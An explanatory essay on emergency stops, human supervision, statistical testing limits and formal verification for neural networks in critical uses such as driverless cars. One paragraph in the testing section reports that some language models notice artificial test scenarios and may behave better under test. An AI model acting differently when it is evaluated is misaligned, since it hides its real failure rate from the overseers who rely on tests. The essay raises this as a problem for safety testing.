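# Emergency Stops and Human Supervision for Neural Networks in Critical Uses

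## The argument and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote down. Neural networks now detect obstacles for driverless cars, interpret medical scans and help to run industrial plant, and in some of these jobs a mistake can kill. Many engineers, lawmakers and researchers hold that a network in such a job should run only with an emergency stop and a person supervising it. They argue that no test or analysis beforehand can show the network to be safe enough. This argument depends on several words that engineers use more narrowly than other people do.

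### The terms, with one example

In a driverless vehicle with cameras, a neural network receives each image and produces a list of objects with their types and positions, and other software uses the list to steer and brake. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters little by little to reduce a measure of the network's errors on a large set of labelled images. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), those errors rarely fall to zero, and even a perfect score on the training images does not guarantee good results on new ones. No engineer writes down the rule that the trained network uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. A learned system is the network plus whatever software or machine it drives, in this example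 the vehicle from camera to brakes.

A critical application is a use in which a failure can cause death, serious injury or comparably grave damage, such as obstacle detection in a car. A dangerous failure is one that leads to harm unless something intervenes. Failing to detect a pedestrian is an example, but detecting one who is not there can be as bad. In *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2023) described a car at 110 km/h that brakes hard for a nonexistent woman with a pram, causing the truck behind to hit it.

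Chambers's case is hypothetical, but failures of detection have killed people. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes how an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The vehicle's sensors had registered her, but in the last five seconds the software kept changing its classification of her, and it braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

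A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose internal workings do not let a person work out why it acts as it does. An engineer can print out every parameter of a neural network and still not know under what conditions it overlooks a cyclist. Bertrand Ricque, a standards expert at the French company Safran, pointed out in Chambers's thread that a trained network always gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is knowing its outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. All this assumes that training ends before the vehicle goes on the road. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, mostly sets aside networks that keep learning in operation, because showing that every possible later change is safe would probably be infeasible.

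Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. If the specification requires the network to report every pedestrian within 50 metres in daylight, engineers verify the network by checking that it does. Validation means showing that the system does what its real use requires, including in situations the specification left out. The specification may not mention a person pushing a bicycle, for example, but the vehicle must still avoid hitting her. For driving, the gap between the written specification and the real need is wide. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as having goals that people can only partly define. Someone who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, and a designer who hands the drive to a computer also leaves it to decide those details. Machine-learning researchers also use "validation" to mean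 checking a network's performance during training, but passing that check does not validate the system in the safety engineer's sense.

### The argument in five steps

The conclusion concerns two safeguards, emergency stops and human supervision. An emergency stop is a function, started by one deliberate human action, that overrides all other functions to end or reduce a danger. Human supervision is a person's ongoing task of watching a system, with the knowledge, time and power to intervene. Both aim at a safe state, a condition in which the system causes no unacceptable danger. A car may be in a safe state when stopped at the roadside, but probably not when stopped in the fast lane.

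1. A critical application needs a very low rate of dangerous failure.
2. For a black-box network, neither testing nor analysis before use can show that the rate is low enough.
3. What engineers cannot show beforehand they must control in operation, by detecting failure and bringing the system to a safe state.
4. Some failures will be of kinds that no designer foresaw, so a person must be able to notice them and stop them.
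5. Critical applications of black-box networks therefore need an emergency stop and human supervision.

The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the use. In commercial jets, the fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. For critical subsystems, engineers look for failure rates below one in a billion. On ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. That is fifty million times as high as one in a billion, and the National Academies judge it essentially impossible to close the gap through statistical learning alone.

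The comparison is loose. Most ImageNet errors would harm nobody on a road, and a vehicle takes many successive images of each pedestrian, which gives it many chances to correct a miss. But these images look alike, so misses may occur together. Nobody can work out a vehicle's rate of dangerous failure from a benchmark score. In 2023, Ricque gave figures for automotive networks, without citing a source. He knew of none with an error rate better than about 3.3 in a thousand, and he wanted to see a rate between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million on test data before even discussing whether such networks were acceptable.

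Most of the argument depends on the claim that testing and analysis both fall short. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, compare networks with conventional software, whose developers make a safety case. This is a reasoned justification, with evidence, that the software is acceptably safe in a given use. The evidence comes partly from tests and partly from analysis of the program, which can cover inputs that nobody tested. For a typical neural network, the analysis is missing. Ladkin finds the same difficulty with IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, whose techniques do not handle software whose internal structure is hard to analyse. He adds that statistical methods could in theory replace these techniques, but that their use for safety-related software is controversial. On this view, tests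 are still evidence, but they have to support the whole safety claim by themselves.

An operator who cannot show that a network is safe can leave it switched off, so the demand for control during operation follows only if someone has already decided to use the network.

Ricque wrote to the mailing list that present-day safety engineering accepts a system on one of two conditions. The first is that engineers can define all the states that lead to a loss and keep their probability tolerably low. The function may then run with full autonomy, as emergency shutdown does in the process industries. The second is that a human is in control and can arbitrate the machine's decisions, which requires that this person can at least perceive and interpret what is happening. Engineers cannot list every dangerous state for a network on the open road, because the situations it may meet are practically endless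 and every training set is finite. Human control is therefore the only remaining option.

Ricque expressed the point as a fraction, the size of the training set divided by infinity, which is zero. Taken literally, this argument would count equally against human drivers and conventional programs, because a driver's experience and a program's tests also cover only a tiny share of possible situations. The important question is how far good behaviour in familiar situations carries over to unfamiliar ones. This is hard to establish for neural networks. The National Academies report that existing methods have trouble determining even whether the training data cover a new input.

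Chambers answered Ricque from his experience with computer control of chemical reactors in the 1970s. A safety authority wrote separate "abort" software that recognised well-established dangerous states of the reactor and moved it to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. This software overrode the control program, which another team had written. Such code can work without a list of everything that might go wrong in the control program, because it reacts to the state of the reactor. This weakens the argument that unforeseen failures require a human supervisor. A failure with an unforeseen cause may still have a foreseeable effect, such as a solid object straight ahead and getting closer, and an automatic device can respond to that. However, roads present more kinds of danger than reactors, and some of them take understanding to recognise.

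Relying on a person to notice a problem also does not guarantee that they will. Ladkin mentions at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to recognise an obstacle (a crossing truck in one case, a metal guardrail in the other) and the driver did not react.

### Two readings of "cannot be fully validated"

A common wording of the conclusion is that a black box in a critical application "cannot be fully validated without" an emergency stop and a supervisor. This claim can mean two things.

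On the weak reading, the stop makes up for missing evidence. Engineers test the vehicle's network as well as they can, but some doubt remains, so the stop and the supervisor limit the harm if that doubt is justified. The tests still provide some evidence that the network itself is safe. Better evidence might reduce the doubt until the safeguards were no longer worth keeping.

On the strong reading, engineers can validate only the network together with its safeguards, so they cannot partly validate the network alone and finish the job later with more evidence. If they remove the supervisor from the vehicle, the earlier validation no longer applies, because it was for a system that included the supervisor.

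Much current engineering advice fits the strong reading better. Adelard recommends that assessors consider the entire system around the AI before they analyse the hazards of the AI component itself. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, describe a design that goes further. Engineers build a supervisory channel with traditional methods, which takes the network off the safety-critical path. The safety claim then depends on the channel, so the network can remain opaque. The difficulty is now in designing the channel, since an overcautious one would make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

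On the strong reading, the supervisor is part of the system, so the supervisor's failures belong in the calculation. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, treats an operator who must act as part of the safety-related system. For a well-designed system, it gives one in ten as the typical assumption for the chance that the operator fails to take the correct action. That makes the operator a very weak component compared with subsystems that may fail once in a billion. This is easy to overlook on the weak reading, which treats the person as an addition to the system.

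Neither reading implies that a stop and a supervisor are enough, since "not without" states only a necessary condition. The strong reading requires something outside the network to contribute to safety, but an automatic device might meet that requirement. The case for a human with a stop button also depends on the claim that some failures will be of kinds no designer foresaw.

### Where the argument came from, and who disputes it

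In 2001 Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for the HSE. Citing that review, Kurd and Kelly, computer scientists at the University of York, wrote that networks had improved performance in medicine, process control and defence, but had only advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Experimenters went further. In the early 2000s, as Ladkin recounts, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network in its control system and a pilot on board.

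An advisory role is a strict form of human supervision, since nothing happens until a person acts on the advice. A driverless vehicle, by contrast, acts unless a person prevents it, and that person may have a second or two to do so. An emergency stop is relevant only when a system can act without waiting for a person.

Use has since moved in that direction. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE survey of about 250 cases of AI in development or use, including the control of autonomous vehicles, robots, machinery and industrial processes. The HSE published the survey in May 2025. Whittaker notes in *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?* that the firms reported on themselves. The survey covers AI in general, so it does not show how many neural networks now act in critical applications without a person's prior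 approval.

Some engineers regard safeguards as indispensable. Ricque's dilemma leads to that conclusion, and Ladkin says part of the challenge is how to encapsulate black-box software within a safety-critical system. Chambers suggests having a separate "abort" AI monitor the others, though if it were also a neural network, someone would have to validate it too.

Others see safeguards as a poor substitute for proof. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one reason in the same thread: a manufacturer can place unreasonable demands on a person supervising an AI, so that the person absorbs the blame for a crash. He wants the manufacturer to be liable in such cases. Other researchers look for evidence about the network itself. Kurd and Kelly proposed that a network should qualify for a critical role if its developers can show that it computes the intended function (or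 a safe part of it), behaves predictably and repeatably while it learns, tolerates faulty inputs and creates no hazardous outputs. Adler and colleagues selected 43 publications and collected 54 methods from them for making networks fit for such roles. Both groups also see a use for safeguards. Kurd and Kelly suggest an output monitor as one way to prevent hazardous outputs, and Adler and colleagues call the supervisory channel and the hardened network potentially complementary.

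The remaining position is that black boxes should not be used in such roles. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, wrote in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that the black box problem may be intractable for neural networks, but that engineers could avoid it by using other kinds of AI. The National Academies note that some safety standards already forbid certain applications of machine learning. Adler and colleagues name object detection in images as a prominent example of a task that traditional algorithms still struggle with, so banning neural networks for that task might amount to banning driverless vehicles. Winfield was ready to accept slower progress, and expected that regulation would have to make it illegal to run a driverless car without an autopilot certified under standards that did not yet exist.

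## What testing can and cannot show

The most direct way to measure a machine's failure rate is to run it and count the failures. In critical uses, however, the tolerable failure rate is so low that even an inadequate machine will usually complete a test without failing. Testers therefore need to know how much they can conclude from a test with no failures.

### How long a failure-free test must run

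If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a failure, so passing that test is only weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

Testers who want to claim, with confidence C, that the true rate is below r need a test in which a system no better than r would probably have failed. The chance of a clean run, e^(−rt), must therefore be no more than 1 − C. Solving for t gives the required length:

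t = −ln(1 − C) / r

To rule out a given failure rate with 95 percent confidence, a test without failures must last about three times the average gap between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. At 99 percent confidence, the multiplier is 4.6. A single failure during the test raises the 95 percent multiplier from 3 to about 4.7. The same multipliers apply when the test is measured in miles or separate trials.

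To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One unit running day and night would take some 340,000 years, and a thousand identical units would still take 340. Road traffic has a less demanding benchmark, which in the US in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

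Modest reliability claims require a manageable number of tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a British nuclear guideline that never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure at 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a developer might well be able to run.

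"95 percent confidence" is also weaker than it sounds. It means that a system at the limit would have failed the test 19 times out of 20, not that the tested system has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. Littlewood and Strigini instead asked what an observer should believe after the test, given what that observer believed before it. They showed that, for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

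For a given amount of testing, an observer can be more confident in a system afterwards only if they were more confident in it beforehand. In one example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the testers have time for only a thousand hours of testing. They essentially have to believe that the system meets the requirement before they begin, and the test adds almost nothing to their confidence.

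### Why the limit applies to all software

The mathematics uses only the number of failures and the length of the test, so it applies to any software, not only neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA applied it to conventional programs such as flight controls. They treated the program as a black box and assumed that each input had the same small chance of causing a failure. A program that just met a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would run for over 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that test budgets rarely allow more than ten.

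Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was to use a statistical model to project how the failure rate falls as each fault is fixed. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program had failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after its sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the requirement, but the programmers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last of those faults to appear.

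Redundancy helps less than it would if failures were independent. Suppose three teams separately write the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions, which failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same problem probably affects a vote among several neural networks, since a half-hidden cyclist is hard for all of them to detect.

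The one exception is a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, because testers can compress centuries of use into a short time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement takes about 16 months, and with one input a month it takes 16 days. A network that makes one decision a day might therefore be testable to a very high standard, if someone can establish the correct answer for each test. A car's network processes many images every second, so its testing cannot be compressed in this way.

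Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. In test data from a command and control system, they found that nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and are left with those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Replacing software with hardware does not help if the hardware is just as complex, because the problem comes from design mistakes.

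A developer's good record adds only a little confidence in its next system. If a development method has produced an adequate system five times out of five, an observer who started with no opinion of the method should still allow a one-in-seven chance that the sixth system falls short. This figure rests on Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, which are generous because they treat all six projects as alike.

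Standards bodies have long known that very high software reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show that software met one. They relied on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar tension within IEC 61508, where one part recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest safety level, and another states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

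Flight-control software also enters service without statistical proof that it meets its reliability target, so a shortage of test evidence is not by itself a reason to single out neural networks. However, developers of flight-control software can supplement testing with an analysis of the code, and a typical neural network lacks such an analysis.

### What is different about neural networks

All the calculations above assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Neural networks are especially vulnerable to a change of environment because they learn their behaviour from training examples. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned to race by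 trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track, a weakness that even thousands of clean laps on the old track would not have revealed.

Engineers can test a physical structure such as a bridge by loading it beyond anything it will have to carry. If it holds, they infer that it will bear lighter loads. This inference works because a bridge responds smoothly to load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally does not respond so smoothly, and that it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under an excessive stress that a designer can identify.

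A change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make an image network misclassify a pedestrian, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on very similar images. Such errors may be rare in ordinary driving, and a random sample of test images would include them at their natural rate. However, an attacker can search for them deliberately, and a failure rate measured on random inputs does not apply to inputs chosen this way.

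Retraining also undermines earlier test results. It may alter every parameter, and nobody can identify a part of the network that is sure to behave as before, whereas programmers can often trace what an edit to conventional code may affect. Littlewood and Strigini worried even about ordinary software fixes, since a bad fix can do unlimited damage and only a long run without failures afterwards can restore confidence. A strict tester would start the 275 million miles again each time a network is retrained.

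Discarding all earlier test evidence when a network is retrained is probably too strict, because the new network usually resembles the old one and is likely to keep most of its good behaviour. But testers would need to say how much of the earlier evidence still counts. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) reports that he and his colleagues have refined their reasoning to allow for changes in a car or its use. He adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

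In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 and concluded that networks that keep learning in operation need checking while they run. They found little work on making results repeatable. None of the papers focused on defining the test configuration precisely, which makes it harder to tell which system a result describes.

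Developers have reported that some large language models, the networks behind chatbots, sometimes remark partway through a test that the scenario looks artificial. If a model behaves better whenever an input resembles a test, its failure rate will be lower in testing than in use. A longer test measures the failure rate in testing more precisely but does not correct this difference. More realistic scenarios may help, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a lack of such remarks does not show that the scenario was convincing.

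### What driverless fleets have measured

Road vehicles offer the best chance of refuting this pessimism, because people tolerate far more failures on roads than in aircraft and companies can run many cars at once. Kalra and Paddock calculated the test mileage needed for several goals. The table gives their results for deaths, injuries and crashes, using human drivers' 2013 rates as the benchmark. The last row assumes a fleet that is 20 percent better than human drivers and gives the miles needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

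| Goal, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate at the benchmark level to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

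Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to assess their fatality rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the shortest of these distances and about 500 years to cover the longest. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. At the time, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained driver ready to take over.

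*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct for large improvements, but it matters little for a 20 percent improvement, where the calculation involves dozens of deaths, and it does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. If a fleet caused 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the approximation gives about 177 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is too few, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact count gives roughly 580 million miles, still far below the 11 billion for a 20 percent improvement, so the mileage needed depends greatly on how much better the cars are.

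Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, using police records and excluding freeways from the human figures. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The crash counts below are calculated from the company's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, the standard method for rare events, and treat the human benchmark as exact.

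| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95 percent (85 to 99) |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82 percent (77 to 85) |
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82 percent (79 to 85) |

These differences are much too large to be chance. Nor does the correction for unreported crashes explain them, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent without it. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists. In the 2026 figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent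 and made up nearly half of the injury crashes that remained. The figures count all crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how many the Waymo car caused.

The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo carries it out on its own service, although operators must report these crashes to the federal road-safety agency and outsiders can check the counts. Waymo acknowledges that it compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and tired ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. It also acknowledges that it cannot match the two groups by time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. The cities it serves have no significant snow, so the results may not hold in a Minneapolis winter. Within those limits, Waymo's cars have almost certainly been involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the same places.

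Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a driverless fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it was no worse. The national rate also includes rural highways and motorcycles, and Waymo advises against comparing its urban driving with national averages. The fleet added about 51 million miles in the three months to June 2026. At that pace, it could pass 580 million miles by early 2028. It would need more than 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock required for a close estimate of a death rate at the human level.

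Derek Jones, a software researcher, criticised the RAND figures on the mailing list in 2025. He asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND had asked whether anyone could show a vehicle to be safe enough before allowing its mass use, and 100,000 cars on public roads would already be mass use. He compared this with aviation, where the authorities can see that most airliner types have had low accident rates, but must decide about each new type before it has a record. He also mentioned another RAND report, which made the case for adopting driverless cars early so that roads would become safer sooner. Early adoption would expose today's road users to a risk for the benefit of future ones.

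The objection to step 2 of the argument is therefore only partly right. That step concerns what people can show before a system is used, while Waymo's record comes from cars that were already carrying passengers. Waymo makes the same distinction. It calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready. Past results are good evidence about a new software version or a new city only to the extent that it resembles the earlier ones. Calculations like RAND's assume that neither the system nor its use changes, and Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally wrong.

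The crash record also reflects the whole taxi service, not just its neural networks. The cars have several kinds of sensor and fallback routines, and remote staff can help when a car is stuck. The crash counts do not show how much each of these contributed, or how the networks would have performed without them. They do show that a vehicle can achieve a low injury rate with nobody in the driver's seat, so if road safety requires human supervision, the supervisor need not be at the wheel.

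## What analysis of the network itself can show

Developers of flight-control software can make up for a shortage of test evidence by analysing the code. A neural network's code is short and nearly the same for every network. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer after layer. An engineer could check this arithmetic in an afternoon, but the network's behaviour depends on the stored numbers, which are called parameters and most of which are weights. Loading different parameters into similar code can turn a pedestrian detector into a program that sorts photographs of moles. VGGNet-16, a well-known image network, has 138 million parameters. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take over four years and reveal little, because a single weight has hardly any meaning on its own.

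### Three aims of certification

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes three aims in certifying critical systems: the specification must be valid, and the implementation must be both understandable to people and correct. Neural networks make all three harder to achieve.

Reviewers can check a conventional specification line by line, but much of a neural network's specification is in its training data. A network that learns lane changes from recorded driving also learns the drivers' bad habits. Cheng and colleagues therefore want developers to validate the data as they would a written requirement, for example by checking that it contains no risky driving. This helps, but even spotless data gives the right answer only for the recorded situations, and training determines how the network behaves in all others.

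Engineers keep conventional software understandable by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and can then ask what any leftover code is for. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "give way to cyclists" to a neural network's particular weights, because the same weights help compute many different outputs. Cheng and colleagues propose linking individual neurons, the units that make up each layer, to the features that activate them. In their case study, the available techniques only partly achieved this.

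To check a program's correctness, engineers measure how much of it their tests have exercised. For the most critical aviation software, they use a criterion called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in an if-then branch affects the outcome by itself. Some networks contain no if-then branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion. Others have a branch in every neuron, and Cheng and colleagues call the criterion intractable for them because the number of branch combinations grows exponentially. Under a more lenient reading, each neuron need only be on in one test and off in another, which is much easier to achieve but leaves almost every combination untested. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds that neurons lack the clear meaning of a program's variables. A high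 coverage score may therefore have little to do with the property the tests are meant to check.

### A proof for a network with two units

Engineers can still analyse a network as a mathematical function. Zhang and Li point out that because its weights stay fixed once training ends, engineers can verify it before use. Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested.

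Suppose a toy steering network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which measure how close the nearest obstacle is on the left and on the right. Each runs from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The network has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with 0.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is how sharply the vehicle steers away from the nearer obstacle. Suppose it would skid if y exceeded 1.5.

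1. **State the property.** For all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, y is at most 1.5.
2. **Bound the output.** The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to settle the question, because it allows both units to reach 1 together. That would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.
3. **Split into cases.** If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

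If the limit had been 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, since the output is 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Splitting the input range also works. If an engineer halves the range of each input and repeats the simple bound on the four combinations, the bound is 1 each time.

Each unit can be on or off, which doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle to analysing larger networks. Practical verifiers avoid splitting most units into two cases, because the bounds they calculate often show that a unit is always on or always off in the range of interest.

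In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying networks of ReLU units is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method is fast at finding one, or ruling one out, for every network. The proof shows that these networks can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a notoriously hard problem that involves choosing true or false for each variable so that a long list of conditions is satisfied. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

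Their program, also called Reluplex, delayed splitting cases as long as possible. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 ReLU units, about ten times the size of the networks that earlier methods could analyse. One property they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

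### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. For each query, a tool must prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers thirteen tools. The table gives selected results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

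| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each query | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image recognition, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
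| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Pixel changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools have made much progress on ACAS Xu, and three settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. NP-completeness has also been less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it concerns the hardest cases. The organisers turned 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables into networks, and four tools solved all of them.

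The safety certificates are the best evidence against step 2 of the argument, the claim that neither testing nor analysis can show a network to be safe enough. A certificate is a small network that marks which states of a machine are safe. The verifier has to show, for every state within the limits, that the marking respects the safety constraints and that a machine starting in a safe state stays in one. Because such a proof leaves no input unchecked, analysis can achieve what testing cannot for small networks with a handful of well-defined inputs. But the proof relies on a model of how the machine moves. In another set of queries, about a small flying drone, that model is a network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

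Each of the 18 queries on VGGNet-16 starts from a single photograph, so the network's 138 million parameters are less impressive than they look. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, give the example of an image of 512 by 512 pixels, each with some 17 million possible colours. The number of possible images of that size has about 1.9 million digits. Most would look like noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to cover one neighbourhood at a time.

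Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that classified 84 percent of small test photographs correctly. The verifier could prove that 66 percent would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57 percent correctly, and the verifier could confirm only 35 percent. These rates would be too low for a system that detects pedestrians.

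Verifiers are programs, and they contain mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A false proof can escape notice if nobody finds a counterexample. A tool called Act, which gave ten faulty answers elsewhere, reported proofs of all 200 properties of two small image networks. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of them. Nobody refuted any of Act's results, so all 200 counted as correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a valid proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit may still fall on the wrong side of it.

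### No formula for a pedestrian

Even a faster verifier would need a property to prove, and for many critical tasks nobody can state one formally. For pedestrian detection, for example, the specification would be a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Anyone who had that formula could use it as the detector. Bensalem and colleagues note that developers turn to machine learning when they cannot program the function themselves.

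Verification researchers get round this by having a person label one photograph at a time. The verifier then tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 queries about a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Such a proof shows that tiny malicious changes to that photograph cannot alter the answer. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover another taken a second later, because she will have moved and many pixels will have changed by more than the proof allows.

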